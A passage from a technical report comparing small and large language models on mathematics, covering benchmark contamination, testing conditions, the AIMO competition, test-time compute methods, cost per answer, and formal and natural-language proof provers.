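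Hochlehnert and colleagues found clearer evidence that some other small models' gains don't carry over to newer tests. Reinforcement learning with LIMR raised Qwen2.5-Math 7B's score on AIME 2024 from 20.7% to 30.7%, but its score on AIME 2025 fell from 8.7% to 7.8%. Gains from supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning traces carried over better. OpenThinker 7B scored 18.2 points higher on AIME 2024 than the general Qwen model it came from, and 18.7 points higher on AIME 2025. They conclude that reinforcement learning had overfitted the models to familiar tests. Contamination of Qwen2.5-Math's original training data could produce the same pattern, if reinforcement learning made the model better at using what it had memorized.

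The 2026 contests provide a better test for more recent models. Four of the models that Prignano and colleagues compare came out in November 2025, too early to have trained on any 2026 problem. The scores are in per cent, and those for Gemini 3 Pro come from other sources:

| Model | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT Feb. 2025 | HMMT Feb. 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 72.9 | 70.9 | 50.5 | 47.3 |
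| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 68.0 | 69.4 | 42.6 | 42.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 39.4 | 44.3 | 27.9 | 31.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.0 | 91.7 | 97.5 | 86.4 |

The three small models did about as well on the 2026 contests as on the 2025 ones, so memorized problems can't account for much of their 2025 scores. Gemini 3 Pro's scores fell more than theirs, including by 11 points on HMMT. The 2026 HMMT was probably harder for strong models, since Limite, VibeThinker-3B and Qwen3.5-9B also scored 8 to 13 points lower on it than on the 2025 round.

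Hassid and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mainly fits a model to the kinds of problem in the tests. If they are right, testing the model on new contests isn't enough, because it will do well on each new AIME but may still fail on other kinds of mathematics.

Limite and VibeThinker-3B, the two strongest small models, came out after the 2026 contests, so those contests can't provide the same check for them. Xu and colleagues instead tested VibeThinker-3B on programming problems from eight contests that the website LeetCode held between 25 April and 31 May 2026, just before the model's release. With four attempts at each of 32 problems, it passed 123 times out of 128, compared with 122 for GPT-5.2 and 127 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This makes it less likely that VibeThinker-3B depends on memorized problems in general, but it can't rule out contamination in the mathematics tests.

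Dekoninck and colleagues no longer use contests as active tests, partly because of contamination. On their monthly sets of research questions, a model almost always scores about the same whether the set dates from before or after the model's release.

### Unequal conditions

Two groups can test the same model on the same problems and get different scores. One reason is that they may use different rules for reading answers. Suppose a model working on the last-digit problem considers 9, the correct answer, but rejects it and finishes with 3. A program that checks only the final answer marks this wrong, while one that accepts the correct number anywhere in the text marks it right. Long reasoning traces mention many numbers, so the second rule can inflate scores considerably. A very strict rule can lower scores by marking correct answers wrong because of their format.

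Prignano and colleagues scored their answers under three rules, from strict to permissive, to distinguish mathematical progress from better formatting. For ArXivMath, they replaced MathArena's grading program after finding that it marked some correct answers wrong and some wrong answers correct.

Scores also depend on the hardware, software and settings used in testing. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran DeepSeek's distilled 7B model on five computing clusters and saw its AIME 2024 score vary by up to 6 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, moved small models' scores by up to 15 points. Another 7B model, s1.1, scored 22.2% with one testing program and 17.7% with another on the same hardware and settings. After the DPO stage, Limite scored 52.3% on BeyondAIME when its answers were limited to 61,440 tokens and 66.0% when the limit was about twice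 that.

These differences affect VibeThinker-3B's published comparison with its rivals. Xu and colleagues averaged 64 attempts at most contest problems and let their model generate responses up to its maximum length. A program and a language model both judged the answers. Xu and colleagues took the rival models' scores from developers' reports, leaderboards and official records instead of running those models under the same conditions.

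Prignano and colleagues also report scores for two of the small rivals, which gives some idea of how much the copied scores matter. For Olmo-3-7B-Think, the two sets of scores differ by at most 1.2 points on the three contests they share. Qwen3.5-4B scores 79.8% on AIME 2025 in Xu's table and 82.2% in the later test. On AIME 2026, Xu's table gives it 84.0%, while MathArena's statistical estimate is 89.7%. The copied scores may therefore have exaggerated VibeThinker-3B's lead over Qwen3.5-4B by several points, but they don't account for all of it.

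The large models' scores could be too high or too low. Their developers have a strong incentive to publish results from favourable settings, while outside testers can get scores that are too low. Dekoninck and colleagues found that unsuitable prompts, limits on tools and failed connections to a company's servers can substantially affect the results. They try to reproduce a developer's figures before publishing their own.

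The best evidence for VibeThinker-3B's reported score of 94.3% on AIME 2026 is a repeat test by Prignano and colleagues, who measured 93.85%. The difference is smaller than the standard error of their measurement, 0.52 points, so lucky runs or generous grading at Sina Weibo can't explain the result. Both teams used the same 30 problems, so the repeat doesn't remove the doubts about contamination or the choice of problems.

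Retests of an older small model have also roughly matched its developer's score. DeepSeek reported 55.5% on AIME 2024 for its distilled 7B model, and three other groups measured 54.4% (Moshkov et al.), 52.3% (Hochlehnert et al.) and 51.3% (Guha et al.). A developer's figure may be a few points too high, but errors of that size don't change the overall conclusion. Limite's scores come from its own developers, who have released the model and their testing program so other groups can repeat the tests.

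### Hidden problems

The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize avoids most of these difficulties. Entrants submit a model and the program that runs it, and the competition platform Kaggle tests every entry under the same computing limits, on problems that have never been online. The trading firm XTX Markets founded the $10 million fund to encourage a publicly shared model that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to PR Newswire's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* (2024).

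That first round ran from April to June 2024, with problems at the level of intermediate high-school contests. Team Numina won with a fine-tuned version of DeepSeekMath 7B, a model close to 8B in size. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper by a later entrant, reports that the model solved 29 of the 50 problems. Its answer to each problem came from a vote among 48 attempts.

Moshkov and colleagues won the second round in 2025 with a 14B model that solved 34 of 50 harder problems, at the level of national contests. They had five hours on four modest graphics processors, about six minutes per problem, with no internet access. Before the final ranking, entrants could submit one entry a day and see its score on a separate set of 50 hidden problems.

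The winning model's score on a published contest was close to its score on the hidden problems. With a vote among 12 attempts, the version closest to the final entry scored 71.3% on AIME 2025, and the final entry then solved 34 of the 50 hidden problems (68%). The match is encouraging but rough, because the two sets may differ in difficulty and the 68% has a standard error of up to 6.6 percentage points.

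A 7B model from the same team did worse on the competition's hidden problems than its published scores suggested. With one attempt per problem, it scored 61.2% on AIME 2025, compared with 57.9% for the winning 14B model, and the two were about level on AIME 2024 and HMMT. Late in the competition, Moshkov and colleagues entered the 7B model with more attempts per problem and a higher length limit, but its leaderboard scores did not match the 14B model's. One explanation they offer is that smaller models fail on a few especially hard problems, which an average score can hide.

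The evidence against the 7B model is limited, because a much improved later version of the main model didn't score high either. The newer models wrote answers about 10% longer, which took up more of the competition's limited time. With 50 problems and one entry a day, the leaderboard was also too noisy to show small differences.

The third round allowed much larger models. *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (Deleted User 968128, 2025), a forum post from 1 December 2025, puts the limit at roughly the size of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. By then the leading entry had already solved 38 of 50 problems. A score of 47 would earn about $1.6 million, compared with $270,000 for first place. The best scores from the three rounds are:

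| Round | Entry | Model | Solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Team Numina, winner | 7B, trained for mathematics | 29 |
| 2025 | Moshkov and colleagues, winner | 14B, trained for mathematics | 34 |
| 2026 | *Model Capability Dominates* | off-the-shelf model, no extra training | 42 |
| 2026 | top of the leaderboard in March | size limit of about 120B | 46 |

The score of 46 comes from the leaderboard and is not a confirmed final result. Each round had different problems, so the table doesn't measure progress exactly. Even so, an entrant who did no training came within four problems of the leader by choosing a strong general model and voting among eight attempts. The paper concludes that the model's ability matters far more than the method for combining its answers.

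This doesn't show that small models have fallen behind under equal computing limits. A model like gpt-oss-120b uses only about 5 billion parameters for each token, so it needs less computation per token than an 8B model that uses all of its parameters, although it needs much more memory. VibeThinker-3B and Limite also came out after the March paper, and their developers don't report AIMO scores. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), proposed in July, would give participants the best AIMO systems in a form they could run themselves. They could then test those systems and the newer small models on the same unpublished problems.

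## How much computation does a small model spend on each answer?

A small model can partly make up for its size by writing longer reasoning traces or attempting each problem many times. Both take more computation per answer, which reduces the savings that make small models attractive.

Minerva provides an early measurement. Lewkowycz and colleagues had Minerva 8B solve each MATH problem 256 times and took the most common answer. This raised its score from 14.1% to 25.4%, still below the 27.6% that Minerva 62B scored with one answer. Generating a token takes about 2 × N operations, so if the answers are equally long, the 8B model used

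(256 × 2 × 8.63 × 10⁹) / (2 × 62.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 35

times as much computation as the 62B model, and did slightly worse. Most of those attempts added little. Voting reached about 97% of its final accuracy on MATH with 64 attempts, which would still cost nine times as much as one answer from the 62B model.

Voting worked better for the 62B model. The scores are in per cent:

| Test | Votes | 8B with votes | 62B, one answer | 62B with votes | 540B, one answer |
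|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 256 | 25.4 | 27.6 | 43.4 | 33.6 |
| OCWCourses | 64 | 12.5 | 12.9 | 23.5 | 17.6 |
| GSM8K | 100 | 28.4 | 52.4 | 68.5 | 58.8 |
| MMLU-STEM | 16 | 43.4 | 53.9 | 63.5 | 63.9 |

With voting, the 62B model beat a single answer from the 540B model on three of the four tests, although on MATH this took about 30 times as much computation. The 8B model with voting never beat the 62B model. Voting selects the answer a model gives most often, so it doesn't help when a wrong answer is more common than the right one.

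Many correct solutions lose the vote. The 62B model solved 84.5% of the MATH problems at least once in 256 attempts. Lewkowycz and colleagues put the figure at 68% or more after allowing for right answers with faulty reasoning. A better way of choosing among the attempts could therefore have raised the model's score well above 43.4%.

### Easy and hard problems

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, gave one of Google's PaLM 2 models extra computation on MATH problems and compared it with a model about 14 times larger that answered once. The smaller model used the extra computation in two ways. In one, a second model estimated after each step how likely the solution was to succeed, and the smaller model continued from the most promising steps. In the other, the smaller model repeatedly revised its own answer.

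The comparison held total computation equal, including pre-training. A smaller model is cheaper to train, and it can spend the saving on its answers. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, and the models generate R tokens in use for every token of pre-training, the smaller one can multiply its computation per answer by

M + 3(M − 1) / R

If a small model is given the same total compute for training and inference as a model 14 times its size, it can use about 258 times its usual compute on each answer when R, the ratio of inference tokens to pretraining tokens, is 0.16. When R is 22, it can use only about 16 times as much, because the compute saved in training is spread over many more answers.

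Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five levels by how often the smaller model solved them. Extra computation generally beat extra parameters on the easier levels and when the models were used lightly, but the larger model usually did better on the hardest problems or under heavy use. The comparison favoured the smaller model in one respect, because it left out the computation for the 2,048 attempts per problem needed to measure difficulty.

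Later work found larger gains, but the best method varied. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that with the right search method, a 1B model can beat a 405B model on MATH-500. The best method depended on the model, the second model that scored the steps, and the difficulty of the problem. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared well-known methods on eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters, generating more than 30 billion tokens, and found that no method was always best.

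Models now learn during training to try several approaches and correct their own mistakes within a single long reasoning trace, so they do much of this searching without a second model.

### ZAYA1-8B and Markovian RSA

ZAYA1-8B, from the American company Zyphra, has 8.4 billion parameters but uses only 0.76 billion for each token, which makes extra attempts cheap. Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, list its training phases:

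| Phase | Maximum length (tokens) | Amount | Main material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, first part | 4,000 | 8 trillion tokens | web pages, code, mathematics |
| Pre-training, second part | 4,000 | 4 trillion tokens | more code, mathematics and reasoning |
| Continued pre-training | 32,000 | 1.2 trillion tokens | 86% long reasoning traces |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 131,000 | 660 billion tokens | 75% long reasoning traces |
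| Reinforcement learning | 82,000 | 1,864 updates | mathematics, puzzles, code, then conversation |

Many reasoning traces were too long for the early training phases. Washbourne and colleagues cut the end of the reasoning from these traces but kept the final answer, so that the model never trained on a solution without a conclusion.

By the 6 × N × D rule, the model's training before reinforcement learning took about 6 × 0.76 × 10⁹ × 13.86 × 10¹² ≈ 6.3 × 10²² operations, 37 times as many as for Limite 1B. Reinforcement learning then raised the model's single-attempt score on AIME 2026 from 68.3% to 89.1%.

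To improve on single attempts, Washbourne and colleagues introduced Markovian RSA (RSA stands for recursive self-aggregation). In its main setting it works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 separate traces for the same problem, each with up to 40,000 tokens of reasoning.
2. A program keeps only the last 4,000 tokens of each trace.
3. For each new attempt, the program picks four of these endings at random and shows them to the model with the problem. The model then writes an improved solution.
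4. The program shortens the new traces in the same way, and the model combines them once more.

Each prompt contains at most about 16,000 tokens of earlier reasoning, compared with up to 160,000 if the program passed on four complete traces. These are the scores, in per cent, for different reasoning lengths:

| Setting | AIME 2025 | HMMT Feb. 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary attempt | 88.3 | 82.7 |
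| 8,000 tokens, each attempt continuing only from its own ending | 82.1 | 75.0 |
| Markovian RSA, 8,000 tokens | 86.5 | 80.8 |
| Markovian RSA, 16,000 tokens | 88.8 | 87.1 |
| Markovian RSA, 40,000 tokens | 91.9 | 89.6 |

At 8,000 tokens, combining attempts added four to six points over letting each attempt continue alone. But many short attempts still scored below one ordinary long attempt. Passing on 8,000 tokens of each trace instead of 4,000 didn't improve the results.

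The best setting generated about 740,000 tokens per problem, and the 16,000-token setting about 440,000. At 0.76 billion active parameters, 740,000 tokens take about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ operations. DeepSeek V3.2, with 37 billion active parameters, could generate about 15,200 tokens with the same computation. It scored higher on both contests, with 93.1% and 92.5%. ZAYA1-8B therefore uses less computation only if DeepSeek V3.2 needs more than about 15,200 tokens per problem.

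The extra attempts don't have to take longer, because a server can generate them in parallel. On Zyphra's system, a light setting with eight traces of up to 8,000 tokens took about 0.4 times as long as a single long trace.

Training a model to use the method probably matters too. ZAYA1-8B was trained to combine endings during both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Washbourne and colleagues saw smaller gains in models without this training, though those models also differed in other ways.

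### VibeThinker-3B and claim-level checking

Xu and colleagues used a different method with VibeThinker-3B, one that improves the vote instead of the solutions. The model makes 32 attempts at a problem and extracts five important claims from each. In the last-digit problem, one claim might be that 50 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. The model then tries to refute each claim, and the attempt gets a reliability score of

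r = (claims upheld / 5)⁵

Each answer's total is the sum of r over the attempts that gave it, and the answer with the highest total wins. Because of the fifth power, a single failed claim greatly reduces an attempt's weight. An attempt with all five claims upheld counts as 1, one with four counts as 0.33, and one with three counts as 0.08.

Suppose two attempts give the correct answer, 9, with five claims upheld in one and four in the other, and three attempts give 3, with three claims upheld in each. A majority vote would select 3, but claim-level checking selects 9, which scores 1.33 against 0.23 for 3.

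This method produced the 32-attempt scores for VibeThinker-3B in the section on competition problems. It raised the model's score on AIME 2025 from 91.4% to 96.7%, but its score on GPQA-Diamond's science questions rose only from 70.2% to 72.9%. Checking helps with errors in reasoning, but the model can't reliably check a claim if it lacks the necessary knowledge. Xu and colleagues compare the method only with single attempts, so an ordinary vote among the same 32 answers might have produced some of the gain.

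If the traces are equally long, 32 attempts by a 3B model take as much computation as one attempt by a model with 96 billion active parameters, and checking them requires more. The total is at least 2.6 times the computation for one attempt by DeepSeek V3.2. VibeThinker-3B beats that model on AIME 2025 and the February 2025 HMMT round only with the checking method.

### The cost of one AIME answer

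Limite 1B reaches similar scores with one attempt. With its 1.04 billion parameters and the average of 29,863 tokens that Prignano and colleagues measured on AIME 2026, an answer takes about

2 × 1.04 × 10⁹ × 29,863 ≈ 6.2 × 10¹³ operations

By webAI's count, Qwen3.5-9B uses 31,200 tokens per answer, which takes 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations. Limite beat it on that exam using a ninth as many operations.

Much larger models with similar scores on the exam would have to write shorter answers than Limite to use the same amount of computation. Qwen3.5-397B, with 17 billion active parameters, would have to finish in about 1,800 tokens, and DeepSeek V3.2 in about 840. Reasoning models normally write far more than this. DeepSeek-R1's solutions averaged 15,500 tokens in Shmidman and colleagues' experiment, and at that length a model with 37 billion active parameters uses 18 times as much computation as Limite.

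Small models usually can't reduce computation further by stopping early without losing accuracy. Liquid AI's *LFM-1B-Math* tests small reasoning models with limits of 32,000 and 4,000 tokens per answer. Under the shorter limit, Qwen3-1.7B's score on AIME 2024 fell from 46.2% to 0.5%. Training Liquid AI's own 1.3B model on shortened traces didn't help, but reinforcement learning that rewarded short solutions made it much less dependent on length. It then scored 27.7% with 4,000 tokens, compared with 45.2% with 32,000.

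### Attention and memory

The figures so far leave out attention to earlier tokens. To avoid repeating calculations, a model stores a set of numbers for every earlier token, called the KV cache, and the chip has to load that cache again for each new token. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, include both the attention calculations and the loading. For a trace of L tokens after a short problem, their formula is approximately

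cost = 2PL + rDL² + IDL²

- **P** is the number of active parameters, so the first term is the simple rule.
- **D** is how many numbers the cache stores per token.
- **r** depends on the design of the attention mechanism and is 5 for Limite.
- **I** is the number of operations the chip could do in the time it takes to load one byte.

The formula leaves out loading the parameters because a busy server loads them once for many requests, whereas each trace has its own cache. The last two terms grow with the square of the trace's length, so doubling the length quadruples them.

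Limite's design limits this extra computation. Only 12 of its 48 layers compute attention over the whole text, and the other 36 cover just the last 1,024 tokens. For an average AIME answer, attention adds about 3.3 × 10¹³ operations, or 53% of the simple rule's estimate. On the harder problems of the Apex Shortlist, where answers average 75,007 tokens, it adds about 120%.

Loading the cache can cost far more than either. Sadhukhan and colleagues report that for 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-0.6B needs a cache of 3.5 gigabytes, almost three times the size of the model itself. Qwen3-32B has 53 times as many parameters but needs only 8 gigabytes. If we assume that I is 300, a 32,000-token trace has these costs, in units of 10¹⁵ operations:

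| Model | Simple rule | Loading the cache | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.04 | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| Limite 1B | 0.07 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.0 | 38.4 | 40.4 |

By the simple rule, the 32B model uses 53 times as much computation as Qwen3-0.6B. With the cache included, it uses only 2.4 times as much. Limite's cache is about an eighth the size of Qwen3-0.6B's, so the 32B model still uses about 17 times as much computation as Limite when the cache is included.

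Sadhukhan and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on AIME 2024, limiting the length of their answers. When they counted only operations, every model size was the best choice for some budget. When they also counted memory, the 14B model beat the 4B and 8B models at the same budget, even at accuracies below 40%. They conclude that a developer with a limited budget should move to a larger model, up to about 14B, before allowing longer answers or more attempts. For DeepSeek's distilled models the threshold was only 7B, so it depends on training as well as size.

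Newer small models may have an even lower threshold, because they are better trained and some have much smaller caches. Sadhukhan and colleagues propose sparse attention, in which the chip loads only part of the cache for each token. In their tests, this raised AIME scores by more than 50 points when the budget was very small and by about 5 points when it was large.

### Cost per solved problem

A model that is usually wrong can use little computation per answer but a lot per solved problem. Computation per solved problem is the computation per answer divided by the share of problems solved. On AIME 2026, by the simple rule, this is 6.6 × 10¹³ operations for Limite and 6.2 × 10¹⁴ for Qwen3.5-9B. The small model clearly uses less computation when it can solve most of the problems in one attempt.

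This also changes Snell and colleagues' conclusion about heavy use. Their small model needed extra computation for every answer to keep up, so the larger model became the better choice as the number of answers grew. Limite needs less computation both to train and for each answer, so heavy use increases its advantage. Its training, excluding reinforcement learning, took as much computation as generating about 27 million AIME answers.

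A small model loses its advantage when it needs many attempts to gain a few more points. When Washbourne and colleagues raised ZAYA1-8B's reasoning limit from 16,000 to 40,000 tokens, it generated about 300,000 more tokens per problem and scored 3.1 points higher on AIME 2025. Each additional solved problem therefore took 300,000 / 0.031 ≈ 9.7 million tokens, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations. A model with 37 billion active parameters could generate about 200,000 tokens with the same computation, so it would make more sense to give that model the problems ZAYA1-8B failed to solve.

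Better training can also add those points with much less computation per answer. On the Apex Shortlist, ZAYA1-8B scored 51.8% in its most compute-intensive setting, which generated 5.5 million tokens per problem. Limite scored 50.8% with single attempts, using about one fifty-fourth of the computation.

Repeated attempts help mainly when someone can check the answers. If a program can recognize a correct answer with almost no computation, a model that solves a problem with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average. By the simple rule, an attempt by Limite takes about one thirty-sixth as much computation as an equally long one by a model with 37 billion active parameters. If the larger model always solves a problem, Limite still uses less computation on average as long as it succeeds in more than 1 attempt in 36, or about 3% of the time. A success rate that low is of little use without a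 way to check answers, and accounting for memory use would raise the threshold.

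## Do small models keep up on proofs and research mathematics?

Programs can check proofs written in a formal language, and small models trained to write such proofs have outperformed a very large model on school-level theorems. They do much worse on university-level theorems and on questions from new research. One 4B model comes close to much larger models on proofs in ordinary language, but only with a great deal of extra computation.

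### Computer-checked proofs

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A user writes a theorem and a proof, and Lean checks that every step follows. For the last-digit problem, both fit on one line:

`theorem last_digit : 7 ^ 50 % 10 = 9 := by norm_num`

The statement before ":=" is that 7⁵⁰ leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 10. The proof is a single command, called a tactic, that does the arithmetic. Harder theorems need long sequences of tactics, often using results from Mathlib, Lean's library of established mathematics. If one step fails, Lean rejects the whole proof, so nobody has to read an attempt to grade it.

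Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *Goedel-Prover-V2* that people checked unsolved problems from an earlier Lean collection and found that more than 80% were mistranslated.

Once a theorem is stated correctly in Lean, even an unreliable model can be useful. If the model proves the theorem in 5% of attempts, the chance of at least one valid proof in 32 attempts is 1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81%, and Lean identifies any valid proof. Counting any success in 32 attempts would overstate a model's ability on the AIME, but in Lean it measures how often the user gets a valid proof.

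The usual test is MiniF2F, with 244 test theorems from high-school competitions up to the International Mathematical Olympiad. These are the percentages that specialist models, or provers, solved:

| Prover | Parameters | 32 attempts | Most attempts tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 7B | 75.6 | 82.0 (8,192) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 671B | 82.4 | 88.9 (8,192) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 8B | 84.6 | 90.2 (8,192) |
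| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 32B | 88.1 | 92.2 (8,192) |
| Pythagoras-Prover | 4B | 86.1 | 89.8 (2,048) |
| Pythagoras-Prover | 32B | 89.8 | 93.0 (2,048) |

With 32 attempts, the 4B model in *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proved about nine more theorems than DeepSeek's largest prover, and the 8B Goedel-Prover proved about five more than DeepSeek's. The DeepSeek model has 167 times as many parameters as the 4B model but uses only about nine times as much computation per token, because it shares R1's design, in which only 37 billion parameters are active for each token.

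The small provers' lead comes from better training, since within each family the larger version still scores higher. The 32B versions of Goedel-Prover and Pythagoras-Prover each score between three and four points above the smaller versions.

Much of that training material came from larger models. Lin and colleagues began by having DeepSeek's 7B and 671B provers write proofs, and fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3 models on them. The 8B Goedel-Prover therefore overtook one of its own teachers. Further training then used three main techniques:

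- **Easier problems from failed proofs.** A Lean command extracts the unproved parts of a failed attempt, and each becomes a new theorem to practise on. Since some of these are false, the researchers also included their negations.
- **Correction.** The model learned to revise a failed proof using Lean's error messages. Two rounds of revision raised the 8B model's MiniF2F score from 84.6% to 86.7%.
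- **Averaging.** Late in training the model became more accurate on single attempts but solved fewer problems in 32. Averaging its parameters with those of an earlier version restored some of the lost variety.

Leang and colleagues then used the 32B Goedel-Prover to write proofs for training their own models, which therefore learned indirectly from DeepSeek's 671B model. They kept only the proofs that Lean accepted, about 800,000 examples. A 27B model rewrote each theorem in five ways, for example by simplifying or generalising it, and Pythagoras-Prover wrote proofs for the new versions. Checking all of these new proofs in Lean would have taken too long, so the researchers trained on them unchecked. Lean accepted 87.8% of a sample of 2,000.

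Leang and colleagues also altered the MiniF2F theorems to test whether the provers relied on familiar statements. Every model they tested lost accuracy. The 4B Pythagoras-Prover fell from 86.1% to 83.2%, and the 32B Goedel-Prover from 88.1% to 83.6%. Pythagoras-Prover had an advantage because it had trained on similar alterations, but its small drop still suggests that it wasn't mainly recalling the original wording.

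### Harder theorems

PutnamBench has 672 theorems from the Putnam competition for university students. The best Goedel-Prover and Pythagoras-Prover results on it come from their 32B models, and even these are low:

| Prover | Attempts per theorem | Solved, out of 672 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671B | 1,024 | 47 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B, with corrections | 184 | 86 |
| Pythagoras-Prover, 32B | 2,048 | 93 |

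Three older 7B provers in Leang and colleagues' comparison each solved between 7 and 10 PutnamBench theorems, with hundreds or thousands of attempts. A prover can therefore solve most of MiniF2F but very little of PutnamBench.

More attempts do help, and fresh ones can be as efficient as corrections. With 32 attempts, Goedel-Prover solved 57 theorems using corrections, while Pythagoras-Prover solved 48 without them. But a correction has to process the failed proof again, which adds to the work of attention. Leang and colleagues estimate that work, for a tokens written after a prompt of m tokens, as

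m × a + a(a + 1) / 2

A fresh attempt has a prompt of about 285 tokens and an output of about 18,700, which gives roughly 1.8 × 10⁸. On this measure, 1,024 fresh attempts total slightly less than Goedel-Prover's 184 attempts with corrections, and they solved 88 theorems instead of 86. One reason may be that a corrected proof often keeps an early logical mistake that a new attempt can avoid.

Neither approach brings these provers near the current best. G-Research's *The Three Horsemen* (2025) describes deliberately simple methods that, without a specialist prover, had found 213 PutnamBench proofs by about December 2025. That was more than twice the 32B Pythagoras-Prover's total from the following June. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* reports that the company's system had proved all 672 problems by 25 August 2026. It took about six hours and $74 per theorem on average, and the most expensive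 proof cost $1,469. A typical proof contained 18 lemmas, or intermediate results.

General models have become just as strong at this level and much cheaper. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) has 100 private problems from advanced undergraduate and graduate mathematics. Each model has 40 turns to search Mathlib and test code before submitting a proof. By 29 October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 had solved every problem, and Sonnet cost $0.56 per problem. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 99% at $0.23 per problem.

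Qwen 3.8 27B, more than three times the size of an 8B model, solved 16% of the problems at $2.30 per problem. It wrote 3.75 million tokens per problem, eleven times as many as GPT-6.1 Sol. Each solved problem cost about $14, compared with $0.23 for GPT-6.1 Sol. A small model that searches at length can therefore cost far more than a large one that needs only a few steps.

The 16% may understate the 27B model's mathematical ability, because Vals AI found that many weaker models use up their 40 turns without submitting anything. DeepSeek V4 also scored 16%, although Lean accepted nearly every proof it submitted. Goedel-Prover and Pythagoras-Prover are not on the leaderboard, so it doesn't show how a small specialist model would do.

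The hardest Lean test here is ArXivLean, which Dekoninck and colleagues build from results in new research papers. They select short statements with proofs that someone could reasonably write in Lean, because models score near zero without that selection. Of the 53 theorems in the September 2026 edition, Claude Opus 5.5 proved 47.2%, Gemini 4 Argon 39.6% and GPT-6.1 Sol 35.8%. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, proved 17.0%. If provers with 4B to 32B parameters solve only a small part of PutnamBench, they would probably prove very few of these theorems.

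### Proofs in ordinary language

Most mathematicians write proofs in words and formulas, which no program can check with certainty, so training a model to write such proofs requires a judge to grade them. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of training on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had trained mainly on problems with checkable answers.

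They collected about 5,000 olympiad problems and had Gemini 3 Pro write a marking scheme for each, with a maximum of seven points. One scheme gives one point for a certain inequality, four for showing that a sequence is bounded, and two for showing that it repeats. Training then had two main stages:

1. **Distillation.** The model learned to reproduce 7,500 proofs by DeepSeek-Math-V2, a 685B model trained for olympiad proofs. The researchers kept incorrect proofs too, since these might still teach the model how to write one.
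2. **Reinforcement learning.** The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, and gpt-oss-20b graded them using the marking scheme. Partial marks gave the model something to learn from even when no proof was complete.

The second stage also trained the model to work in rounds. It reasoned for a while, a second model summarized its progress, and the next round started from the problem and the summary. This let it use far more reasoning than it could write in one attempt.

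The scores below are percentages. IMO-ProofBench and ProofBench require proofs, while IMO-AnswerBench requires only final answers. The ProofBench used here is unrelated to Vals AI's test of the same name.

| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| after distillation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| QED-Nano, after reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
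| QED-Nano with repeated attempts | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.1 | 47.5 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-V2, 685B | 57.9 | 60.6 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.7 | 66.7 | 83.2 |

Distillation on a very small collection of 7,500 proofs nearly doubled the first score. Reinforcement learning added almost nothing to that score but raised the ProofBench score by 11.6 points. It also reduced a side effect of distillation. The distilled model had learned to imitate the form of long proofs without their substance, and it often repeated itself for hundreds of thousands of tokens when it couldn't solve a problem.

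In a single attempt, QED-Nano trails DeepSeek-Math-V2 by 16 to 18 points on the two proof tests. Recursive self-aggregation, which ZAYA1-8B also uses for its repeated attempts, closes the gap. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) explains that the model combines its proofs over several rounds, then compares the last ones in pairs and keeps the better of each pair until one remains.

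This takes about 2.05 million tokens per problem on IMO-ProofBench, 22 times as many as one attempt. By the simple rule, that is about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations. If DeepSeek-Math-V2 uses 37 billion parameters per token, as DeepSeek's other models of about this size do, it could generate 220,000 tokens with the same computation. Qu and colleagues estimate that QED-Nano is still at least three times cheaper to run than Gemini 3 Pro.

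The comparison also depends on the judge, Gemini 3 Pro, which graded all the proofs, including its own. An experienced member of the QED-Nano team checked a sample and agreed with most of the grades, but found that Gemini occasionally scored proofs too high. On one problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Gemini gave credit to a long calculation that the reviewer rejected for an algebraic error and too many gaps.

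Generous grading can make models look closer in ability than they are. Dekoninck and colleagues compared automatic grades with human-reviewed scores for models' proofs on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the successor to Gemini 3 Pro, gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 66.1%, while the reviewed score was 47.0%. It gave its own proofs 85.7%, while the reviewed score was 74.4%. Its grade for GPT-5.4, the strongest of the three, matched the reviewed score of 95.2%. If Gemini 3 Pro is also most generous to weaker proofs, QED-Nano's true gap is wider than the table shows.

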